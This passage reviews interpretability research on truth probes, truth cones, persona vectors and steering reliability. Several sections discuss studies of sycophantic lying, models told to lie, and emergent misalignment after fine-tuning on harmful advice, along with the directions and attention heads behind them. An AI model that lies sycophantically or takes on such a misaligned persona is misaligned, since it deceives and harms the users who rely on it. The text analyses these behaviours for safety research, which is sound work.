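Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. They used three models with up to 8 billion parameters and seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two sets of general knowledge questions, but usually not between dissimilar ones. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and higher similarity was correlated with better transfer (0.59). Most pairs of sparse probes, which use only some of the coordinates, shared less than 15% of them.

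Azizian and colleagues also tried to build a probe for each task from the other six. A probe trained on those six datasets together performed worse than one trained on the task itself, and so did the best mixture of the six tasks' probes. They concluded that models have several "irreconcilable" geometries of truth.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Unrelated directions in a space this large are almost orthogonal, so a similarity well below 0.5 can still indicate substantial overlap. A single probe trained on all seven datasets also performed only slightly worse than the seven separate probes. So one direction can work on every task, even though researchers can't find it when they leave a task out of the training data.

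Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked for where transfer fails by making statements harder to check while keeping the subject the same. The factual statements ranged from "The city of Paris is in France" to claims about how many of five or six listed cities are in a given country. The arithmetic statements had one, two or three operations. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. A probe that guesses at random scores 0.5, and one that ranks every pair the wrong way round scores 0.

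At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single facts transferred well to negated and combined facts. But a probe trained on counting over two cities scored only 0.57 on counting over five, while a probe trained on counting over five scored 0.82. A probe trained on two arithmetic operations scored below 0.65 on three.

These failures may have different causes. The score of 0.82 shows that Llama's activations contain some information about the harder counting task, so the weaker probe must have missed it. In multi-step arithmetic, true and false statements were thoroughly mixed in the activations, and the model may not have worked out the answer. If so, the failure is not evidence of a second truth mechanism. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could judge the statements correctly, and the harder statements were also longer.

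The results also depend on the layer and the prompt. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on single facts scored close to 0 on their negations, but by the middle layers it scored well. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of only presenting it, made the directions for simple facts nearly orthogonal to the earlier ones. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions by using different layers or prompts.

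### Truth cones

Cosine similarities between probes say little about how many directions can change a model's answers. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, therefore searched for truth cones, using the method that Wollschläger and colleagues had developed for refusal. They gave five models simple statements about cities, animals and chemical elements, and restricted the answer to "Yes" or "No". The search looked for directions that changed "No" to "Yes" on false statements when added, and "Yes" to "No" on true statements when ablated. They then sampled 64 directions from each cone and measured how often the answer switched:

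| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

In the three larger models, many directions can clearly switch the answer. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the four-dimensional cone worked better than the two-dimensional one. Every four-dimensional cone contains two-dimensional ones, so the low figure for two dimensions is probably due to the search failing to find a better cone, not to a limit of the model.

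The cones may represent a tendency to say yes rather than truth. In every case, adding the direction was meant to produce "Yes" and ablating it was meant to produce "No", so a direction that simply made the model more likely to say yes would pass both tests. When Yu and colleagues allowed any answer, the models sometimes used words from other languages, such as "Sí". This shows that the directions control more than a single English token, but it doesn't rule out a tendency to say yes, because "Sí" also means yes. Questions such as "Is this statement false?" would separate the two possibilities, because the truthful answer about a true statement would be "No".

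As with refusal, a cone can also surround a single direction. Suppose that direction is at the center of a five-dimensional cone. If the five weights are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, they average 1/2 and their squares average 1/3. A typical sampled direction then has a squared cosine similarity with the center of about

(5 × 1/2)² / (5 × 5 × 1/3) = 0.75

Ablating it would remove about three quarters of the signal, which could easily be enough to switch the answer.

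### A spectrum from general to specific

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that a model can have truth directions of every degree of generality at once. Some would work in all domains, some in only one, and others in several. Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and five types of truth:

- definitional (a triangle has three sides)
- empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level)
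- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor)
- ethical (whether an action is wrong)

They added two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who favored one answer. An answer counted as a lie if the model switched from its original choice to the user's. In the honest examples, the user favored the model's original choice. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so agreement alone couldn't distinguish lies from honest answers.

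In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so a true statement counted as a lie.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain. The probes for the five types of truth also worked well on one another's domains, but scored only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies. A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each as the best individual probe.

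The expectation-inverted result is partly due to how the set is labeled. The labels are the reverse of factual truth, so a perfect fact detector would score 0 on the set, not 0.5. A probe trained on this set scored 0.28 on the five types of truth, which would be 0.72 with its sign reversed. A probe that succeeds on all the domains can't be measuring factual truth, because it has to score true statements high in ordinary prompts and low after the instruction to be dishonest. It may measure whether the model is saying what the situation calls for.

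### Predicting which probes transfer

Ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.56). Ying and colleagues replaced it with a version weighted by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

The version weighted by variance explained 98%. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83, because their weights differ only on the second coordinate, which varies little. This matters in practice because Ying and colleagues' activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. The probes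 for definitional and empirical truth had an ordinary cosine similarity near zero, yet one of them reached an AUROC of 0.99 when tested on the other's type of truth.

The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples, so it is unsurprising that it predicts transfer so well. If one probe is almost perfect on a domain, any other probe with similar scores there must also do well. The result shows that ordinary cosines are poor evidence of separate truth mechanisms, which weakens the geometric part of Azizian and colleagues' argument. It doesn't show what causes two probes to agree or explain their failed transfers.

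### Isolating general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues looked for general directions by training a probe on all the domains, removing its direction from the activations and training another probe on what remained. Repeating this gave several orthogonal directions that worked across domains. The first was between 85% accurate, on logical statements, and 100% accurate, on a set of lies about insider trading. They then removed directions that only some domains shared, and finally searched each domain separately. The directions from this last search were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in most others.

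They also used a different method to erase everything a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth. Probes for the other types remained almost perfect in their own domains, but some no longer transferred to other domains. This suggests that domains share directions in overlapping groups. However, all of these tests measured what new probes could still detect, not what the model used.

For a causal test, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. The measure was the change in

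log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Most of the 14 domain-specific directions raised the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's, with a mean change of +0.05 across all 14. The general direction lowered it by 0.07 on average, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more. These effects are small, since a change of +0.05 raises the ratio itself by about 5% and −0.07 lowers it by about 7%. Steering had the largest effect when the model already strongly favored the correct answer, and very little effect when it favored the wrong one. The helpful directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

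Ying and colleagues suggest that probes can read a general direction because it is a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. A simpler explanation they offer is that the general direction mixed factual truth with sycophancy, while the test contained only factual questions. This explanation fits the harm done by the sycophancy direction. Including sycophantic answers would test the general direction more fairly.

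### Effects of post-training

Ying and colleagues also compared base models with their chat versions. Probes trained on the types of truth other than ethical truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Chat training therefore seems to make sycophantic lying look less like other falsehoods. In Qwen models, the difference appeared only when they constrained the probes' weights more strongly.

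They suggest this change could explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But training could equally have made the models more sycophantic in some other way. The chat version of Llama 70B gave sycophantic answers only 8.5% of the time on these questions, and nobody has shown that moving the representations back would reduce that rate.

### One truth mechanism or many

When a truth probe trained on one domain fails on another, the model may have many truth mechanisms, or it may have one that the probes recover badly. For example, suppose true statements in domain A produce the activation (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), while in domain B true statements produce (1, −1) and false ones (−1, 1). The difference-in-means directions are orthogonal, and neither separates true from false statements in the other domain. A probe trained on both domains would find (1, 0), which separates them perfectly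 in both.

In one model with these activations, the first coordinate is the truth signal, and the second is a side feature that accompanies truth in domain A and falsehood in domain B. Another model has two separate truth signals, one along (1, 1) for domain A and one along (1, −1) for domain B. Because the two models have identical activations, their probes must also be identical, so neither failed transfer nor successful joint training is evidence for one model over the other.

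Ablating the shared direction (1, 0) could distinguish the two models. The first model would lose its only truth signal and could no longer judge statements in either domain. In the second model, each signal would lose half its strength but keep the right sign, so its judgments could survive. Ablating (1, 1) would be less informative, because both models would fail in domain A and be unaffected in domain B.

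Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed a similar ambiguity in real models. The prompt stated a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model had to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be detecting either one. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to play this game, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit with rivals. A probe trained on both cases scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may just have read a copy of the bit from the prompt.

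A small change in the training prompt can reverse a probe's result. Jayabahu trained one probe on Llama-3.1-8B with a standard prompt and another with a variant of it. Both probes scored perfectly on new ally cases under the variant, but on rival cases the first scored 0.986 and the second 0.080. A researcher with only the second probe might have concluded that the prompt had hidden the truth.

For simple facts, the evidence favors a shared signal that probes sometimes miss. Probes tend to fail less on negated and reversed statements in later layers and larger models, which would be surprising if each kind of statement had its own mechanism. The evidence on lying is more mixed. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examined twelve open models and found that sycophancy and lying rely on the same small set of attention heads. Probes trained on sycophancy also transferred to lying,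 contrary to what Ying and colleagues found in chat models. The probe results may differ because the studies used different datasets. Sycophancy and lying could also share heads but have separate directions, since one head can write different signals to the residual stream.

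## Persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as malice or humor, whereas a truthfulness direction concerns only whether a particular statement is true. Researchers can make a persona vector from little more than a description of the trait. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, using it for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Later studies confirm that such vectors can steer traits. They also suggest that very different vectors can have the same effect, and that very different traits can depend on the same attention heads.

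### From a description to a vector

The researcher starts with a written definition of the trait. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) defined evil as actively seeking to harm, manipulate and cause suffering to humans. For each trait, it used five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model to show the trait and the other telling it to behave well. The model answered the same 20 questions under all ten prompts, giving 200 responses.

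A second language model, the judge, then scores each response from 0 to 100 on how strongly it shows the trait and on how coherent it is. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) kept only coherent responses that showed the intended character, with a cutoff of 50 on both scores. The researcher averages the residual stream over all tokens in each remaining response and takes the difference in means.

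The vector partly reflects text the model has already written, as do the refusal and sycophancy directions taken from finished answers. Part of it may also represent having been told to play a role, because the system prompt is still in the context. The vector also depends on how the trait is defined. Izawa and colleagues' definition of sycophancy covers both praise and agreement, which have separate directions. It also includes sacrificing factual accuracy, which is close to hallucination.

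Researchers use persona vectors to monitor a model's outputs for a trait, to steer the trait up or down, and to track how fine-tuning changes it. Monitoring requires only that the trait is readable, and steering requires that it is controllable. Tracking requires that the trait is readable before and after fine-tuning, and that the direction represents the same trait in both versions of the model. Otherwise, a shift along the evil vector could come from a change in topic or tone. None of these uses requires the trait to be compactly carried or cleanly removable, so their success isn't evidence of either property.

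In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used steering to estimate how often an unsteered model would give sycophantic or made-up answers. They used a vector to make these answers more common, then weighted each one by its probability without steering divided by its probability with steering. An answer that steering makes 100 times as likely therefore counts as a hundredth of an answer. This took about 5% as many samples as ordinary sampling. The weights also correct for anything else the vector changes, so it doesn't even have to isolate the trait.

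### Borrowed role vectors

Reducing sycophancy may not require a vector made from examples of sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used vectors for general roles from a library published with *The Assistant Axis* (2026). Each role vector is the difference between a model's activations while it plays the role and its activations as the default assistant. For comparison, they also built a targeted vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

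They tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 philosophy questions, each with a user's opinion and two possible answers. They added each vector at one middle layer and measured

log P(answer that matches the user's opinion) − log P(other answer)

They also measured the share of questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic answer. That share was 59.7% in Gemma and 84% in Qwen before steering. The vectors changed the two measures as follows:

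| Vector | Gemma, log ratio | Gemma, sycophantic answers | Qwen, log ratio | Qwen, sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

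On average, the three role vectors reduced the log ratio 68% as much as the targeted vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. But they reduced the share of sycophantic answers slightly more than the targeted vector did in Gemma, and only 62% as much in Qwen. Qwen's log ratio averaged 3 before steering, so the Judge vector could lower it by 1.7 and still leave most answers unchanged.

Qwen also became less sycophantic with many random vectors. The role vectors' effects on its log ratio were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma. The Gemma result is therefore better evidence that the roles' particular directions matter.

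The roles' names poorly predict their effects. Vectors for agreeable roles, such as Peacekeeper, did not reliably increase sycophancy. Steering toward a Contrarian role reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen, steering away from it did. Kelkar and colleagues also chose the strength and sign of each vector using separate sycophancy questions, so the method still needed some sycophancy data.

### Why low similarity doesn't mean separate mechanisms

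The cosine similarity between each role vector and the targeted vector was below 0.17 in absolute value. Kelkar and colleagues conclude that the vectors are geometrically separate, but they do not conclude that the vectors work through distinct mechanisms. Cosine similarity compares the vectors only at the layer where the researchers add them, and their later effects depend on which components use them. Refusal vectors with low cosine similarity to each other, for instance, took effect through largely the same connections.

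Kelkar and colleagues point out that a small shared component could also have a large effect, but that seems unlikely to explain the result in Gemma. The targeted vector points toward sycophancy, and its cosine similarity with the three role vectors was zero or positive. Adding a role vector therefore moved the activations slightly toward sycophancy along the targeted direction or not at all, yet the model became less sycophantic. Most of the effect must come from the rest of the role vector, but that part could still affect the same later components as the targeted vector. To find out, researchers would have to trace which heads and MLPs respond to each vector, or block the path through which one vector acts and test whether the other still works.

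### Three attention heads for six traits

Izawa and colleagues asked whether a few attention heads could control a persona. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humor, passion and a defeatist character they called "loser". Besides the usual vectors in the residual stream, they computed a vector at the output of each attention module and MLP.

The direction in the residual stream changed gradually over the early layers, turned sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed nearly constant. Steering the output of that attention layer greatly increased most traits, while steering MLP outputs had little effect.

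The researchers then scored each head in the layer by taking the dot product of its contribution with the whole layer's vector. The scores add up to the squared length of the layer's vector, and each score is that head's share of it. For example, if a layer had three heads contributing (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, −1), its vector would be (4, 0) and the scores would be 12, 4 and 0, which add up to 16. In both models, the same three heads were among the top contributors for all six traits, and Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads.

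To test whether the heads were necessary, the researchers induced a trait in Qwen with system prompts and set the output of high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then also in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply, while ablating random heads caused no such drop. Coherence and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed stable.

This is good evidence that a small group of heads carries a persona, though the ablated group covered three layers and was larger than the three heads in the paper's main claim. The personas tested also came from a system prompt, and the heads might copy the instruction to be evil or funny from the prompt to the response. If so, ablating them would stop the model from playing a character but wouldn't affect sycophancy that it learned in training and shows without being asked.

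Steering only these heads usually preserved coherence better than steering the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues varied the steering strength and calculated the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humor in Qwen, the score was 60.7 when they steered the heads and 17.8 when they steered the residual stream after the MLP, the usual place to steer. Across six traits, each increased and decreased, steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

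The exceptions in Llama came from steering toward evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For hallucination, steering the heads gave a score of 38.5, compared with 56.3 for steering the residual stream just after attention. Izawa and colleagues suggest that harmful responses involve circuits for factual reasoning and following instructions as well as style. Two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, had style modulation heads in several layers, so control may be less concentrated in larger models.

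The study is evidence that a small number of attention heads carry prompted personas in the two smaller models. But it also suggests that no single trait has a mechanism that could be removed on its own, because deleting the heads that carry evil would also remove much of the model's ability to be funny or passionate on request.

### Trait directions in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B to trace when directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor appear. Models at this stage don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex as malicious or kind, for example, and had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do.

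Vectors extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining already worked. The traits could have appeared even earlier without being detected, because the method fails until a model can write coherent text that shows the trait. The evil vector reached its full effect early, whereas the humor vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors made by shuffling the labels of the responses.

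Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the finished chat model. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reduced the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors but did not eliminate it. The results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on its chat version.

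These results suggest that trait directions come from pretraining rather than chat training. The directions may still change during pretraining, since the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end. The steering vector for evil was about half as long as a typical activation. An early vector of that length would therefore move the activation along the final direction by about 15% of the activation's length (0.3 × 0.5). That may be enough to steer the model even if the rest of the early vector has no effect.

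The direction also depends on the kind of text it comes from. The researchers made three evil vectors for the final pretrained model, from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. The cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5, but each vector raised evil scores on the other kinds of text, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not statistically significant. The vectors also produced different kinds of evil, with more attacks by characters whose pride had been hurt from the description vector and more harm justified by moral ideals from the dialogue vector. There may therefore be no single evil direction.

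### Overlap between traits

Evidence on the overlap between the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination is mostly indirect. In the models Izawa and colleagues studied, the same attention heads write all three vectors, but one head can write different signals for different traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the evil and impolite vectors changed in parallel during pretraining, which suggests they are related.

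Other studies have compared vectors for personality traits. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) reports preliminary results in which a sycophancy vector was most similar to one for extraversion and had little or no relation to those for conscientiousness or openness. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a positive similarity, probably because text about anxious people often mentions poor attention.

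Some overlap may come from how researchers make the vectors. Izawa and colleagues begin all their contrasting prompts by telling the model it is a helpful assistant. Subtracting similar averages makes vectors more alike, as it did for the eleven categories of refusal. A high cosine similarity between the evil and sycophancy vectors could therefore mean only that both traits differ from ordinary helpfulness.

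### Do misaligned models share a direction?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets had very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. They also used one model's direction to suppress misalignment in another. This suggested that each dataset had strengthened the same trait.

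Li, Dai and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the similarity between directions depends on the format of the training data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure computer code had a similarity of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B, rewriting the medical advice as code produced a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 to the original.

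In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, ablating the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%. If both directions represented the same trait, ablating either one should have reduced misalignment. The increase is harder to interpret because ablation might have weakened something that normally keeps the model well behaved. Ablating unrelated directions would help test this.

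Models trained on different kinds of bad advice seem to share some of the components involved in misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each fine-tuned model, they copied the output of each of 368 attention heads into the original model and ranked the heads by how much this moved the original model's activations toward the misalignment direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three models.

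They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output:

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall. These heads clearly contribute to misalignment, but the remaining misaligned answers must have other sources. The overlap in the rankings is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of responses, written by the medical model. They note that the directions may also reflect content or style. All three datasets also consisted of advice, a format for which Li and colleagues found high similarity too. The test used only nine prompts and still has to be repeated with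 models trained on other formats.

Misalignment from fine-tuning also differs from an evil persona produced by a prompt. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on insecure code, models gave more evil answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and evil score. When a system prompt told the original models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. A persona vector made from evil prompts may therefore miss some of the changes when used to track fine-tuning.

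In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehavior using eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, which a single evil score would not show.

### Disposition or style of speaking

A model with a malicious disposition would tend to choose harmful actions in many situations, even when its tone was polite, while one with a malicious style might only sound threatening. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) distinguishes a trait's internal representation from the tendency a model expresses in a described situation and from the model's behavior on broader social tasks. Most tests of persona vectors measure the expressed tendency, but a disposition should also affect behavior on the broader tasks.

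In an example from Kelkar and colleagues, steering changed only the style of Gemma's response. A user presented a philosophical view and asked the model to evaluate it. Without steering, Gemma flattered the user and agreed. With the Skeptic vector, it wrote "I must respectfully disagree" but gave the same multiple-choice answer.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to separate the speaker's character from the wording of the response. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B write a response under a neutral prompt, then fed that response back through the model twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical both times, its wording couldn't explain the difference in activations. Nadaf collected these differences in four domains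 and found a small set of shared directions.

These persona directions had an overlap of 0.18 with a set of directions Nadaf derived from differences in style, where 1 would mean that the two sets span the same space. This suggests that the persona directions capture more than the styles tested, but contrasts such as formal and casual writing might not include a menacing tone.

The persona directions also had strong causal effects. Adding them to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention may have prevented it from representing a reckless speaker.

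Removing the same directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Three attempts to remove the trait by editing the weights failed. After one of these edits, Nadaf extracted the persona directions again and found that about 97% of them lay in the space the edit was meant to clear. The trait was easy to induce, but these methods did not cleanly remove it once the model had learned it.

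### How the judge affects the answer

In this research, a judge model usually both selects the responses that define the vector and scores the responses that steering produces. If the judge gives high scores to theatrical villainy, the vector will come from theatrical responses, and the same judge will then rate steering as successful when it makes responses more theatrical.

A steered response can get a high evil score because the model is telling a story about an evil character, which is different from being disposed to harm anyone. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' study, a steered model was asked to continue a sentence about Alex getting revenge. It described him as a psychopath who enjoys torture, and the judge gave the text an evil score of 94.8.

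Checks on the judges are reassuring mainly for clear cases. In the same study, people agreed with the judge about 91% of the time on pairs in which it had scored one response below 20 and the other above 70. Li and colleagues compared human and judge scores on 200 randomly chosen responses and found a correlation of only about 0.6. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the extraction with a different judge and got nearly the same vectors, with cosine similarities of at least 0.93. This shows that the vectors don't depend on one judge's quirks, but both judges could still tend to confuse tone with intent.

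The scoring method can change which intervention looks best. Kelkar and colleagues tested Qwen on 16 true and false factual claims to check that steering against sycophancy hadn't made it disagree with facts. By a simple keyword count, the targeted vector got 9 answers right and the Skeptic vector got 13. When an AI reviewer looked for the correct fact in each response, both got all 16. Some correct answers had been marked wrong in the keyword count because of their phrasing.

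Multiple-choice answers avoid much of this problem in tests for sycophancy, and fact-checking could do the same for hallucination. To test for evil, researchers would need tasks in which a model can cause measurable harm while staying polite.

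## Behaviors that a single vector steers poorly

Much of the research on refusal, sycophancy and persona traits started from a vector that worked. Researchers have less reason to write about behaviors that their vectors fail to change, so the well-known cases may be unusually easy to steer. Steering looks less effective in surveys that cover many behaviors at once.

### How often steering works

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models toward 150 concepts. A third were formatting, such as writing in capitals, a third were conversational habits, such as asking a clarifying question, and the rest were personas, topics and general styles. For each concept, they made a difference-in-means vector from 50 examples with the concept and 50 without it, then added it at 45 strengths while the model answered 50 ordinary requests. They counted an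 answer as a success if it showed the concept and still addressed the request coherently. Steering succeeded only 16% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

This rate probably understates how many concepts a vector can control, because it seems to average over all 45 strengths. Weak steering usually changes nothing and strong steering makes the text incoherent, so a concept would score 20% if steering worked perfectly at nine strengths and failed at the other 36. The useful range also differs between concepts and is sometimes so narrow that a researcher who tries only a few strengths could miss it. Formatting was the hardest to steer, with success rates of 9% to 12%, compared with 20% to 30% for the other two groups.

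Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with simply telling the model how to behave. They tested 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, always adding the vector at layer 15, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behavior:

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
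| misalignment, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Style was the fifth kind, and its results varied widely. Steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This is plausible for public figures, because a name in the prompt lets the model retrieve different facts as it writes, while a fixed vector adds the same thing at every token. The rest of the ranking is less certain. When they varied the steering strength, stock characters and style had the highest peak scores, while personality and misalignment had lower ones. Only public figures steered poorly in both comparisons.

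The failures with capital letters also show that poor steering proves little about the model. A model that writes in capitals when asked must have some mechanism for doing so, but the vector doesn't activate it.

### Distance and agreement

Bas and Novak found no sign that steering works better when activations with the behavior lie farther from those without it. Across the 50 behaviors, the correlation between separation and steering scores was −0.045. But they describe "separation" in one place as a distance between activations and in another as a difference in the judge's scores, which would not measure geometry. Even a distance between average activations ignores how much the individual examples vary.

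Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured whether different training examples give similar steering directions. The experiments used the 7B chat version of Llama 2 and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one disposition, such as preferring $10 now to $100 in a week. For every training question, Braun took the activation with the answer that matches the disposition filled in and subtracted the activation with the other answer. The steering vector is the mean of these differences, and directional agreement is their average cosine similarity to that mean.

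Suppose each of two behaviors has two training questions:

| | Individual differences | Mean | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior 1 | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 |
| Behavior 2 | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 |

All four differences have the same length, √10. For behavior 2, most of each difference cancels in the average. The resulting vector is a third as long as the one for behavior 1, and its direction matches neither question well.

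Braun found this kind of cancellation in the real data. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the sets that steered best, and more than four times as long in the sets that steered worst. If all the differences in a set had equal lengths, the agreement would be about 0.5 in the best sets and less than 0.25 in the worst.

Sets with higher agreement showed larger steering effects. This is partly because Braun added each vector at its original length, and low agreement makes the vector shorter. A short vector should still make the matching answer more likely, so the share of questions on which steering made it less likely is better evidence. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets and was higher where agreement was low.

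### Signal and noise

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested several predictors on 38 datasets and six newer models. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared distance between the two averages by the spread within the two groups:

ratio = (distance between the means)² / (variance with the behavior + variance without it)

Here each variance is summed over all coordinates. If the means are 3 apart and the variances add up to 3, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the means are 6 apart but the variances add up to 36, the ratio is only 36/36 = 1, despite the greater distance.

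This may explain why Bas and Novak found no relationship. On the persona datasets in Llama 3.1 8B, the model Bas and Novak used, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that steering success had a correlation of −0.03 with squared distance alone and 0.70 with the full ratio. Distance was a better predictor in the Qwen and Gemma models, where its correlation with success was between 0.60 and 0.72. In Llama 3.1 8B, though, its rank correlation with success was still 0.49.

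To find out why the ratio works, they built artificial activations with a known true direction. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched that direction, which suggests that steering fails when averaging recovers the wrong vector. But the vector in this experiment was wrong only because of random variation, which more examples would reduce. Random variation can't be the main problem in Braun's data, because in most sets the vectors from 150 questions were already nearly identical to those from 500. If those vectors are wrong, the cause must be something that affects the whole dataset, or the behavior may have no single direction.

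### The Linear Accessibility Profile

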